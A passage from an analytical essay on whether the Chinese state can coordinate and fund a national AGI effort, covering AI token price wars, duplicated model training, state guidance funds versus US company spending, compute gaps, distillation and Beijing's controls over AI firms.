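Chinese AI companies use much of their money and computing power to compete with one another. They undercut each other's prices, hire away each other's researchers and train similar models on chips that all of them are short of. The Chinese word for this is *neijuan* (involution), competition so intense that rivals spend more and more for no collective gain. This rivalry is the main evidence against premise 2 of the race argument, that the Chinese state can coordinate the country's companies in pursuit of AGI.

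Lin (2026) grants in *Forged in a Knife Fight* that Beijing can legally compel companies, but argues that market forces drive Chinese AI as much as state direction does. The state still has a large role in this account, and a price war is better evidence of what the state is doing now than of what it could do.

### How a price war over tokens works

Developers sell access to their models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and get an answer back. They charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word, and usually quote a price per million tokens.

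A developer pays to create a model, mostly for research and training, and also pays for the chips, electricity, storage and networking used to answer customers. "Selling below cost" can mean charging less than it costs to answer customers, in which case the company loses more with every sale. It can also mean covering that cost but not the cost of research, in which case more sales reduce the loss, though the company may need a great many to break even.

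Zhipu recently stopped selling API access for less than it costs to provide. In the first half of 2025, its API business had a gross margin (the share of revenue left after direct costs) of minus 0.4 percent. A year later the margin was 24.6 percent, according to *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026), a report published by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网.

DeepSeek's prices are among the lowest, but the company seems to make a healthy margin on them. Zhou (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, reports that Liang Wenfeng told investors in May 2026 that the API business aims to earn back the cost of its equipment within ten months. If the equipment lasts five years, it would bring in six times what it cost, a gross margin of about 83 percent, which is close to the 82.9 percent reported for the first seven months of the year. An unnamed insider quoted in Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as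 technology improves* (2026) thought DeepSeek's price was approaching the cost of the electricity alone. That is hard to reconcile with the reported margin, unless the insider meant only DeepSeek's lowest rates, such as 0.025 yuan per million tokens for input that its V4-Pro model has already processed and stored.

Large companies can also subsidize cheap tokens with revenue from other businesses. Alibaba and Baidu sell cloud computing, ByteDance sells advertising and Tencent sells video games. A customer who comes for a nearly free model may stay to rent servers and storage, so a cloud company can treat its losses on the model as a marketing expense. Alibaba's cloud division had revenue of 41.6 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *오픈AI발 가격 경쟁에 중국 LLM도 가세...상용화 역량이 성패 가른다* (2026). At that rate, the division takes in about as much in two days as Zhipu did in the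 first half of the year. A start-up has no such business and must match the price with its investors' money.

### From the first round to the latest

DeepSeek set off the first big round of price cuts in early May 2024 by offering its V2 model for 1 yuan (about 14 US cents) per million tokens of input and 2 yuan per million of output. On May 15, ByteDance priced its main Doubao model for businesses at 0.8 yuan, which it said was 99.3 percent below the industry average, according to *ByteDance's Volcano Engine Starts Price War in China's Enterprise LLMs Sector* (Lv, 2024). On May 21, Alibaba cut the price of its Qwen-Long model from 20 yuan to 0.5 yuan. KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China* reports that Baidu responded four hours later by making two of its Ernie models free. These were lighter versions, as Fortune (2024) pointed out, rather than Baidu's best models. Nothing in this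 sequence suggests that a ministry was setting prices.

In September 2025, DeepSeek cut its API prices by more than half. Prices across the industry rose for a while in early 2026, but another round of cuts began in May. DeepSeek made a 75 percent cut to the price of its V4-Pro model permanent, and the phone and car maker Xiaomi cut the price of one of its models by up to 99 percent. In *AI for less*, a report in the Alibaba-owned South China Morning Post, Jiang (2026) describes further discounts in June. Tencent cut the price of one of its own models by nearly 70 percent, MiniMax halved the price of its new M3 series, and Alibaba offered half off its newest model during a midyear shopping festival. ByteDance gave rebates to users of its platform for building AI agents. Analysts at Bank of America Securities attributed the intense competition to "limited capability gaps" between the companies,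 since a developer whose model is no better than its rivals' has little to compete on except price.

By August some developers were trying to get out of the price war. Chen (2026) reported in *Chinese AI firms shift toward monetization* that leading companies were raising prices and introducing new commercial licenses. DeepSeek began charging half its peak price at off-peak times to keep its chips busy in the evening, then cut prices again in September when a new design reduced the memory it needed. With Kimi K3, Moonshot competed on performance rather than price. Zhou estimates from an outside test that running K3 on rented chips would cost about $17.70 for a million input tokens and a million output tokens combined.

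These companies are following different commercial strategies, as one would expect of independent businesses. But price cuts alone don't show that China is unusually disorganized or that it couldn't organize a Manhattan Project. In the United States, OpenAI made the largest API price cut in its history that same summer.

### What the losses come from

Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so they must publish their accounts. The figures below come from Zhipu's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) and MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), except MiniMax's research spending, which comes from *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%* (卜, 2026). The adjusted loss leaves out items such as share-based pay and changes in the book value of financial instruments.

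| First half of 2026 | Zhipu (million yuan) | MiniMax (million US dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 954 | 117 |
| Gross profit | 252 | 21 |
| Research and development | 2,131 | 297 |
| Adjusted net loss | 1,964 | 293 |
| Adjusted net loss a year earlier | 1,752 | 139 |

MiniMax's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025* (2026) reports a loss of $1.87 billion on revenue of $79 million, but an adjusted loss of only $251 million. Zhipu's adjusted loss for 2025 was 3.18 billion yuan on revenue of 724 million yuan, according to Quartr's *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company H2 2025 earnings summary* (2026).

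These losses come mostly from research spending rather than the price war. If Zhipu had doubled all its prices in the first half of 2026 without losing a customer, it would still have lost about 1 billion yuan. Its average API price did more than double, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* (2026), but its adjusted loss still grew. Low prices do make it harder for start-ups to pay for research out of sales, so they depend on outside funding.

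Zhipu can now also raise money on the stock market, without Beijing's help. Its shares were first sold at HK$116.20 and closed at HK$1,195 on August 31, although they had fallen by about 60 percent from their June peak. State-led funds had backed Zhipu earlier, but it still had to compete with Alibaba and Tencent, two of its other investors.

### Many models from scarce chips

The number of companies that build their own large models is a better measure of duplicated training than the total number of AI services or companies. The Cyberspace Administration had registered 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025, and Lin cites an official count of 5,100 AI companies, but many registered services run on someone else's model and most AI companies never train a large one. Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax all build their own. In October 2026,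 The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* reported that three big companies from other parts of the technology industry were also building models from scratch, as if Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash had all decided to compete with OpenAI.

Lin writes that the 2024 price war severely weakened the middle tier of developers. New competitors are still entering, and income from their other businesses makes them better able to survive low prices. So far the field does not seem to be narrowing toward a national team. It still could, and a defender of the mobilization claim might compare the current competition to the early rounds of an Olympic selection, when many contestants are still competing for places on the team.

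All these developers need the same chips. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* notes that China's leading developers have repeatedly named computing power as a core limit on their ability to compete with American developers. A simple calculation shows roughly how much they lose by dividing it among themselves.

Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens of text takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or *C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D* in total. Zhipu mentions the "Chinchilla" rule in its results, which recommends about 20 tokens per parameter. With *D* = 20*N*, the total is *C* ≈ 120 × *N*², so the recommended model size grows with the square root of the amount of computation.

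Suppose ten Chinese developers together have enough computing power for 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. If they pool it, they can train one model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. If they split it equally, each can train a model with about 316 billion parameters on 6.3 trillion tokens, a little under a third of the pooled model's size and training data.

Pooling would also save time. If ten developers each need 100 days to train a smaller model, their combined chips could in principle train one in 10 days. The pooled group could then train ten models in sequence over the same 100 days, correcting each model's mistakes in the next, whereas ten developers working separately may all make the same mistake at once.

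The calculation overstates what China would gain from pooling. Chips of different makes in different cities are hard to combine into one machine, and developers need many of them for experiments and for serving customers. Independent teams also try different ideas, while a single national team might commit everything to a bad one. Developers can also improve a model without making it larger. Zhipu kept GLM-5.3 the same size as its predecessor and spent a month on additional training for long tasks, after which the model completed over 50 percent more of the work in the company's own coding test. When a developer publishes its model's weights, others can build on them, which reduces some of the duplicated effort.

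American laboratories also train rival models in parallel, but they have far more computing power to divide, so each can still do very large training runs. Duplication hinders China more because it has fewer chips.

### Local governments' data centers

The state causes some of the waste. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in the DigiChina collection on the new Five-Year Plan, says that local governments raced to build data centers to meet digitalization targets, often paying little attention to whether the local grid could supply the power or whether anyone needed the computing. State-owned companies and government agencies also kept their own machines instead of using the cloud. Schaefer cites a state-backed think tank's estimate that China's cloud utilization rate is about 28 percent, against roughly 60 percent in the United States. As a result, small, scattered data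 centers compete for the same limited supply of AI chips and use them less efficiently than a large cloud company would.

The provinces also back rival companies. Lin counts more than thirty provincial governments with their own money and preferred firms, some of which are based in other provinces. The Jamestown Foundation treats Anhui's plan for general AI as one of the local experiments behind a national AGI project. According to Lin, the plan gives competition with other regions as the reason for its investments. Anhui's officials may still be serving Beijing's goals, but they seem to be thinking mostly about other regions.

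Beijing's Five-Year Plan calls for "orderly construction" of data centers, with more central control over where they are built, and for a national network that would send work to idle ones. Schaefer thinks the state can do the most good here, because officials can do little to speed up the engineering of better chips. The network is a real attempt at coordination, and it would make computing power easier to direct. By proposing it, Beijing also admits that, as of 2026, local officials had put a lot of that computing power in the wrong places.

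### The campaign against involution

Xi has called for a deeper effort to "rectify" involution-style competition, and People's Daily repeated the call in July 2026. That year's government work report listed controls on production capacity, technical standards, enforcement of pricing rules and quality inspections as ways to do this.

Most efforts to curb price wars come from China's market regulator. In July, The Beijing News reported that the regulator had begun 16 special campaigns in the first half of the year. It had also approved 52 mergers and similar deals in industries at particular risk of involution, such as cars, solar panels and lithium batteries, so that companies could combine instead of fighting over price. By the end of August, officials across the country had handled 29,000 cases of shoddy goods sold at low prices, according to the state news site China.com.cn. The regulator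 is also helping to revise the Price Law and plans to investigate the costs of companies that start malicious price wars. In Global Times' *China's top market regulator to curb 'involution-style' competition* (2026), its spokesman Shu Wei said companies would learn to compete on quality "rather than burning themselves out in a race to the bottom."

These accounts of the campaign do not name AI models as a target, although developers were making some of their deepest price cuts at the time. The planned rules on selling below cost could in principle apply to tokens, but Beijing has reasons to leave AI alone. Its main AI policy is to get the technology into factories, hospitals and offices, and cheap models help with that. The Five-Year Plan also aims to lower the cost of computing for smaller companies. The Global Times article on the summer's price cuts attributed them to better technology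 and did not suggest that they should stop.

There is no sign that Beijing has seriously tried to stop AI companies from undercutting each other, so the price war isn't evidence that they have ignored an order to stop. It shows that the state doesn't direct the companies' commercial decisions, but not whether it could.

Cars and solar panels are a better test of Beijing's control, because it has asked companies in those industries to end their price wars. The campaign continues, with new rules planned through 2030, which suggests that asking has not been enough. Yet the same regulator fined seven online shopping and delivery platforms a total of 3.6 billion yuan in the first half of 2026 for letting unlicensed food sellers operate. Three of the platforms belong to Alibaba and one to ByteDance, so the state can punish companies that build China's AI models. Getting hundreds of companies to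 give up market share is harder, especially when local officials want companies from their own areas to win. A rule that took effect in February is meant to stop government departments from artificially creating involution, so the central government evidently regards some officials as part of the problem.

This evidence weakens premise 2 but doesn't refute it. Beijing can restrict what companies do, as it did when it limited imports of Nvidia's chips, and restrictions are fairly easy to enforce on a few large companies. But a joint AGI effort would require rivals that now poach each other's researchers to share researchers, methods and chips, and there is little evidence that Beijing has made AI companies do anything like that.

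### The example of electric cars and solar panels

The best reply is that China has won this way before. Provinces and cities backed rival makers of electric cars and solar panels, many of which failed, and the survivors became the largest producers in the world. In the DigiChina collection, Jeremy Wallace, who studies Chinese politics at Johns Hopkins University, calls the green technology revolution "a huge mess that just might save the world" and gives the figures for solar power. China installed 55 gigawatts in 2021, 315 in 2025, and about 950 over the five years. Its factories can now make 1,000 gigawatts of panels every year, more than three times what the country installed in its best year, which gives China enormous industrial power as well as enormous overcapacity.

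The example is good evidence that a wasteful industry can still be strong. Rivalry forced manufacturers to cut costs, and it trained engineers and suppliers whom the survivors could hire when other companies failed. Something similar may be happening in AI. Zhipu reports that it cut the cost of producing a token by 80 percent in the first eight months of 2026, while running its models on more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips. A company under less pressure might not have worked so hard on chips whose limited memory made them harder to use.

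But the analogy does not support premise 2. Beijing encouraged the solar industry with subsidies and targets, and then had to ask manufacturers to stop cutting prices. If AI follows the same path, China could become a formidable competitor that Americans have good reason to take seriously, even without anyone coordinating its laboratories. Its strength would therefore be a poor reason to believe that the Chinese state is running a Manhattan Project.

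AI also differs from solar panels in ways that matter for a race to AGI. Panels from ten mediocre factories all add to a country's electricity supply, but ten mediocre models don't add up to an excellent one. Solar manufacturers could also expand without taking much from their rivals, because China could produce more of nearly everything the industry needed. AI developers compete for scarce advanced chips, so the weak ones leave fewer for the stronger ones.

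Chinese solar companies could succeed without inventing the solar cell or making the world's most efficient panel, because customers mostly wanted cheap panels. The same strategy could work for AI in phones, factories and customer service. But if the first country to build AGI gains a decisive advantage, a cheap model released a year later would be little help.

AI may also be harder to export than solar panels. Foreign buyers took many of the panels that China could not use. The AI developer MiniMax already earns 60.8 percent of its revenue outside mainland China, but governments may be warier of a foreign model that handles their data than of a foreign solar panel. Rhodium Group warns that if rich countries restrict Chinese connected technology, the industrial scale that makes China strong could become "stranded excess capacity."

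## Chinese state funds and US private spending compared

Premise 3 of the race argument is that the Chinese state controls enough money and computing power to reach AGI. People who accept it often cite the headline sizes of Chinese state funds and lending programs, several of which are worth a trillion yuan or more. But four American companies plan to spend about as much in 2026 as the largest of these programs would together supply over seven years.

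### From a pledge to an investment

A government guidance fund is a state-backed investment fund meant to draw private money into chosen industries. Officials announce a target size. The government commits part of the sum, and the fund's managers look for state companies, banks, local governments and private investors to commit the rest. The managers then collect the committed money in installments as they find investments. Only the money collected so far counts as paid-in capital. Many guidance funds put their money into smaller funds, which must also find outside investors before they buy shares in a company.

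Guidance funds can raise less money than they announce and invest less in companies than they raise. A 2021 CSET study reported that by early 2020 officials had set up 1,741 of these funds with a combined target of 11 trillion yuan, but that the funds had raised only 4.76 trillion, about 43% of the target.

Comparing a Chinese state fund's full size with one year of American spending makes the fund look 10 or 20 times bigger than it is. A fund may last 15 or 20 years, investing in the first half of its life and selling its holdings in the second, whereas companies report capital expenditure by the quarter or the year. When one state fund invests in another, both also count the money as part of their size, so the same yuan can appear in two headlines.

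### The main funds and pledges

China's largest chip fund is the third phase of the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund. It started in May 2024 with registered capital of 344 billion yuan and a 15-year term. It invests in chip factories and the equipment and materials they need. Six big state banks promised about a third of the capital and told their shareholders they expected to pay it within ten years. Rhodium Group puts the fund at $47.5 billion. At the late 2026 exchange rate of about 6.7 yuan to the dollar, it is worth $51 billion, roughly what Congress appropriated for the American chip industry in the CHIPS Act of 2022.

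The national AI industry fund, set up in January 2025, is the closest of these vehicles to a state fund for building AI itself. It has 60 billion yuan ($9 billion). Most of that came from the third Big Fund, so adding the two funds together would count that money twice.

The national venture guidance fund is nominally much larger. Officials announced it in March 2025 with the aim of raising about a trillion yuan over 20 years. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, the published version of his testimony to Congress, Chan (2026) values the fund at $138 billion and names robots and other "embodied" AI as a key target. When the fund opened in December 2025, officials said it would mainly back start-ups valued at under 500 million yuan. They also said it would put no more than 50 million yuan into any one investment, an amount Zhipu spent on research every four or five days in the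 first half of 2026.

Bank of China, one of the big state banks, promised in January 2025 to provide at least a trillion yuan to the AI industry over five years. At least 300 billion of this was to come through shares and bonds, which leaves most of the rest as credit that companies must repay. A bank of that size would have lent a lot to technology companies anyway, so some of the trillion may not be additional funding.

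The table divides each headline sum evenly over its period. It leaves out the AI industry fund, to avoid counting its money twice, and includes the national computing plan that Bloomberg reported in June 2026.

| Program | Headline size (billion yuan) | Period | Billion dollars a year | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third Big Fund | 344 | 15 years | 3.4 | Chip factories, equipment, materials |
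| National venture guidance fund | 1,000 | 20 years | 7.5 | Young technology companies |
| Bank of China pledge | 1,000 | 5 years | 30 | Finance for the AI industry |
| National computing plan (draft) | 2,000 | 5 years | 60 | Data centers and networks |

The total is about $100 billion a year. Funds tend to invest early, so for the next few years it might be fairer to assume that the Big Fund spends its money in five years and the venture fund in ten. That would raise the total to $115 billion a year. None of the four programs is mainly intended to train a frontier model.

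### The $295 billion computing plan

More than half of that total comes from a plan that was still a draft when it was reported. Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*, published on June 9, 2026, cites unnamed people who said the National Development and Reform Commission and other agencies were preparing to spend around 2 trillion yuan on data centers over five years. State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of them, and Chinese suppliers such as Huawei would provide at least 80 percent of the technology. The money would come mainly from government bonds and state investment funds, with the rest from bank loans and private capital. Some of it could therefore also appear elsewhere in the table.

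Reuters carried the story the same day but credited it to Bloomberg, so the two reports count as one source. The Commission and the finance ministry did not answer Bloomberg's questions. But the number has some official support. Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) notes that three agencies issued guidelines for national data infrastructure in January 2025, and that officials said at the launch that the work would drive about 2 trillion yuan in total investment over five years.

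The two accounts may define the 2 trillion yuan differently. "Total investment" would normally include private companies' spending, but Bloomberg's sources said the figure leaves out spending by companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. If the officials' version is right, the state's contribution is smaller than $60 billion a year. Bloomberg's sources also gave a figure of at least 5 trillion yuan for a version that includes the power grid. That would be about $150 billion a year, but much of it would pay for electricity infrastructure that serves everybody.

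This plan is the closest thing here to state mobilization of computing power. It has central planners, state operators and a 2028 deadline for joining scattered facilities, many of them underused, into one network. But its stated uses are in health care, transport and city management, and Bloomberg found it unclear how the network would work alongside the private data centers where companies such as Alibaba develop their models. A government could later use such a network for an AGI project if it decided to pursue one.

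### What the companies spend

*Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a Fortune report from the end of October, gives the capital spending plans of four US companies for 2026. Amazon expected to spend $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total is as much as $740 billion, or over $2 billion a day. At that rate, the four companies would spend the equivalent of China's entire national AI industry fund in less than five days.

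The $740 billion includes some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's spending on warehouses. But it leaves out every other American company, including SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and planned to spend up to $88 billion.

Chinese companies are also spending far more than they used to. *一个季度烧掉1319亿！腾讯、阿里All in AI* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, puts Tencent's capital expenditure from July to September 2026 at 81.4 billion yuan, more than six times the amount in the same months of 2025. Alibaba spent 50.5 billion, up 60 percent. Together they spent nearly $20 billion.

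Alibaba had earlier promised to spend 380 billion yuan over three years, and it spent almost a third of that in two quarters of 2026. Some of the increase went to higher prices rather than more computing. The company explained the increase partly by rising costs for chip components (饶, 2026, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*).

ByteDance may be spending the most. In May, *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) reported that the company had increased its budget and given a larger share of it to Chinese chips, partly to heed Beijing's call. By September, a budget of up to $70 billion for 2026 was under discussion, more than double the year before, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？* (丁, 2026). If so, one private company could spend more this year than the state's computing plan would in an average year.

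ByteDance also raised money abroad. *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company set out to borrow $20 billion and ended up with $29.6 billion because banks offered more than it had asked for. Citigroup and JPMorgan, two of America's largest banks, coordinated the loan. It is for general corporate purposes, so it need not all go to AI, but it is odd for US banks to organize credit for one of the richest companies in a supposedly state-mobilized effort.

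Even a deliberately generous estimate of Chinese spending falls far short of what the four American companies spend. If Alibaba and Tencent had spent at their third-quarter pace all year, and ByteDance spends the full $70 billion, the three would spend about $150 billion, a fifth of the American total. This overstates Tencent's spending, which was unusually high in the third quarter. Adding the $115 billion a year from the state programs, and ignoring any overlap, brings the Chinese total to about $265 billion. The four American companies still spend 2.8 times as much.

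The estimate also suggests that the gap in private spending is closing. Rhodium Group found that American companies spent five times as much as Chinese ones on data centers in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025. The 2026 figures are not strictly comparable, because they cover all capital expenditure and not only data centers. But if ByteDance's plans are real, the ratio is probably well below ten to one again. A narrowing private gap would be a better reason to worry about China's resources than the trillion-yuan funds are.

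饶 reports that Eddie Wu told investors in November that Alibaba might lower its long-term targets for computing power and total investment, because governments around the world were changing their rules on access to computing. Wu expected new export controls to affect the following year's services. Alibaba had sold new shares in August to pay for AI, but by November it seemed to be worried mainly about getting supplies.

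### What the money buys in China

All these comparisons use the exchange rate, but across China's whole economy a yuan buys nearly twice as much as that rate implies. Doubling the generous Chinese total to account for this would give about $530 billion, which is much closer to $740 billion but still below it.

Data centers are a special case, however, because much of their cost is chips, which are not cheaper in China. If processors make up 55 percent of the cost, the middle of Aschenbrenner's range, and everything else costs half as much in China, a data center that costs $100 in America would cost 55 + 22.5 = $77.50 in China. At that rate, $60 billion a year would buy what $77 billion buys in the United States. But the state plan relies mainly on Chinese chips. If those deliver half as much performance for the money, the top of Aschenbrenner's 2024 range, the same data center built entirely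 with them would cost 110 + 22.5 = $132.50, and the $60 billion would buy only what about $45 billion buys in the United States. Better Chinese chips would raise that figure, but on these assumptions cheap labor and land do not make up for the chips' lower performance per dollar.

Electricity is a stronger objection. Chan says China added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025. Rhodium Group estimates that by 2030 China will have enough spare electricity for 280 gigawatts of data centers, more than double what the United States will have. Huawei's leading system needs 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computing, which cuts the Chinese figure to the equivalent of about 110 gigawatts. Rhodium still thinks that is ample to match total American computing power in 2030. Power shortages could delay American projects that already have the money and the chips, whereas China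 cannot make or buy nearly as many advanced chips as it could power.

Bloomberg notes that local subsidies lower the cost of building in China, and most of the figures here leave them out. A complete comparison would include them, along with the tax breaks that many American states offer data centers. The Chinese subsidies would have to be enormous to close a gap of several hundred billion dollars a year.

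Bank credit and private investment are easy to count twice. If a state bank lends Alibaba money for a data center, the loan funds Alibaba's capital expenditure, so only one of them belongs in the total. Likewise, the venture guidance fund's trillion yuan already includes the outside money that officials hope to attract. State credit also matters because a company whose lender is willing to wait for repayment can keep building when investors lose confidence. Tencent and Alibaba both spent more cash than their operations brought in during the third quarter, and 金融界 reports that their shares fell sharply. Three of the four American companies also spent more cash than their operations brought in, but they have no state bank under instructions to help them.

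The computing plan would cost 400 billion yuan a year, less than 2 percent of what the Chinese government spends, and Beijing could afford several times as much. The evidence so far indicates that it has chosen not to spend on that scale, and that more money would not quickly buy the chips.

### Whether state investors pick well

A smaller fund could do more good than a bigger one if it chose better companies. Two studies of Chinese venture capital give reasons for both doubt and optimism.

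Colonnelli, Li and Liu (2024), in *Investing with the Government*, ran an experiment with Chinese investment firms. They showed the firms' managers profiles of possible investors with randomly varied characteristics, and the managers knew their answers would affect which real investors they were matched with. On average the managers preferred investors without government ties, and the best-performing firms disliked government money most. The main reason seemed to be fear of political interference. If this holds for AI, state funds will tend to go to managers with fewer alternatives.

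*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) compares AI companies backed by government funds with those backed by private funds. The government funds chose companies that looked weaker at the time and were spread over more of the country, which is consistent with officials also serving regional goals. Those companies later grew faster than the privately backed ones, and private investors often followed the government's lead. This counts against the assumption that state money is simply wasted, though it does not show that officials are better judges, because weaker companies have more room to grow.

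Neither study tests whether the state could pick the one laboratory most likely to reach AGI. The Big Fund's investments in chips are a closer comparison, because chip factories also need very large sums for a long time. The fund's record is mixed, but a state that tolerates scandals and losses for a decade can still end up with a competitive company. Anticorruption investigators detained the fund's general manager in 2022, but the fund also invested in the memory-chip maker YMTC, which had 13 percent of the world market for flash storage in early 2026 despite American sanctions, according to figures that Rhodium cites.

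### Computing power and the gap between models

The clearest result of American spending is a large lead in computing power. The United States had 75 percent of the world's AI computing power in April 2025 and China had 15 percent, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI that Rhodium Group also uses. The estimates count computing power by location, so China's share leaves out the foreign data centers where Chinese companies rent American chips. They are also more than a year and a half old, and both countries have built a great deal since.

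China's chip output limits how fast it can catch up at home. Rhodium estimates that in 2027 Chinese factories could make the main processors for about 1.2 million of Huawei's AI chips on pessimistic assumptions and over 6 million on optimistic ones. Nvidia shipped 6 million of its more powerful Blackwell chips in the year to the third quarter of 2025. Even the optimistic figure depends on a supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. American rules bar foreign companies from selling it to China, and Chinese manufacturers have not yet shown they can produce it in volume.

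The gap in models is much narrower than the gap in computing. Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests into a single score of a model's general ability. Every model that has set a new high score since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by three to fourteen months. The estimate of about half a year that VandeHei reported falls within this range. Such comparisons cover only released models, and a laboratory may keep a better one for its own research.

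American companies spent ten times as much in 2025 for a lead of perhaps half a year. This complicates the argument about premise 3 for both sides. Chinese models should be further behind if computing power decided everything, so a supporter can say that China needs far less money than the totals suggest. A skeptic can answer that following costs less than leading, and that the premise requires enough resources to reach AGI first.

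Remarks by Liang Wenfeng in May 2026 lend the skeptic some support. Rhodium reports that he told investors the largest American models used 800 billion parameters at a time, while a lack of computing power limited Chinese developers to tens of billions. He meant active parameters, the ones a model uses for any given token. Kimi K3 activates an estimated 50 to 100 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters. Liang attributed the gaps in talent and applications to the same shortage, because a laboratory that can run few experiments trains few good researchers and loses them to richer laboratories. He had a reason to stress the shortage, since his listeners might pay for more chips, but figures for chip output and spending also support his account.

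### How much distillation explains

One explanation for the narrow gap is that Chinese developers have distilled American models, training their own models on the American models' answers. These answers serve as worked examples that would otherwise have taken a lot of computing power or human labor to produce.

Few people deny that Chinese laboratories distill US models, but they disagree about how much it matters. Anthropic has published a report attributing large-scale campaigns to DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have described similar campaigns run through networks of accounts that hid who was behind them. In November 2026, Reuters cited an unnamed US official as saying that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among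 several.

Chan agrees with the second view, arguing that distillation can improve a model only so much and that Chinese laboratories have published real innovations that American researchers recognize. One example in Rhodium's report is a technique in Kimi K3 that reportedly made training about 25 percent more efficient for less than 2 percent more computing. Chan also lists smuggled chips and rented foreign data centers among the likely causes, though these, like distillation, are not Chinese ingenuity.

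The American companies know best how many questions suspicious accounts have asked, but they compete with the developers they accuse and would benefit from a crackdown. The Chinese developers know what went into their training data but have good reason to play it down. Rhodium Group concludes that without better information about who uses American models and chips, it will remain hard to tell how much Chinese progress depends on them.

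Tighter American rules would offer a rough test of Chinese dependence. If Washington cut off both distillation and rented chips and the gap between the best American and Chinese models then grew to two years, the US official would look right, though it would be hard to tell which cutoff had mattered more. If the gap stayed at about half a year, Chinese developers would have shown that they could keep up with much less money and computing power, and premise 3 would be more plausible than it looks from the spending figures.

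## Could Beijing mobilize the sector later?

A supporter of the race argument can concede that China has price wars, idle data centers and modest state budgets, and still reply that the Communist Party could end all of this by decree. On this view, the party only tolerates the rivalry among Chinese companies, and no court or election would stop it from intervening. This is the strongest answer to critics who call China fragmented, and Beijing gave it new support in 2026 by tightening its control over AI companies and their employees.

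### What officials can do to a company

The mildest form of control is a presence inside the company. Chinese law provides for party organizations in private firms, through which officials can pass on instructions and learn what managers are planning. The state can also buy a small stake that comes with special rights. In 2021, Reuters reported, a fund backed by the internet regulator acquired 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and one of its three board seats. A state director can object to a product or press the company to buy from domestic suppliers, but neither helps the company's engineers find a better way to train a model.

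Officials have also restricted travel. Since early 2026, some leading AI staff at Alibaba, DeepSeek and other private companies have needed approval to go abroad. In September, according to a Bloomberg report summarized by the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, officials told prominent founders and executives about wider limits, and some of their spouses and children now need approval too, even for short trips. Such limits, which fall short of a total ban, used to apply mostly to managers of state companies, scientists in sensitive fields and some top academics.

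New State Council rules that took effect on September 15 go further. According to *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), officials can stop people from leaving the country if they are suspected of breaking export or technology-deal rules in a way that might harm China's industries or technology. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore warned in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that the offenses can be vaguely defined, so outsiders will learn only from actual cases how far the new rules reach.

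These travel limits would help a government planning a national AGI project, because it would already know whom it needed and could keep them in the country. But Bloomberg's sources said the aim was to stop technology and expertise from reaching the United States, and the limits don't change whom researchers work for or which models they work on.

Model registration gives officials power over a product's launch. Baidu waited months to release its chatbot to the public, but a laboratory can keep training while it waits. The Cyberspace Administration runs the registration system. In September 2026 it was also investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot on suspicion of passing users' requests to Anthropic's Claude, according to a Gizmodo report relayed by the Ukrainian site InternetUA. If the companies were also training on Claude's answers, ending the transfers would protect Chinese data but might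 make the next Chinese models slightly worse.

Beijing can also block a sale. After Meta bought Manus, a developer of AI agents, for $2 billion, the Chinese government made Meta undo the deal. The government then moved to limit American investment in companies with sensitive technology. These measures keep Americans from acquiring Chinese technology, but founders have less reason to start a company in China if they can't sell it to a foreign buyer or take a foreign investor's money.

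Control over chip purchases is the most important of these powers. So far Beijing has used it to build up domestic chipmakers, which has somewhat hindered its laboratories. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, describes laboratories that still want more high-end chips and lose engineering time adapting their models to Chinese chips. Officials could instead send most of Huawei's new chips to a single laboratory. Unlike the other measures, this would directly help the laboratory train a better model. There is no public evidence that Beijing has tried it.

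### The scenario in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario based on forecasts, describes how Beijing might take over the sector. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. In the chapter "China Wakes Up," set in mid-2026, China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power, and its best company, the fictional DeepCent, is about six months behind the leading American company. China's leader has always preferred factories to software and distrusted software companies. But party hawks persuade him that he can no longer ignore the race to AGI, and he starts to nationalize AI research.

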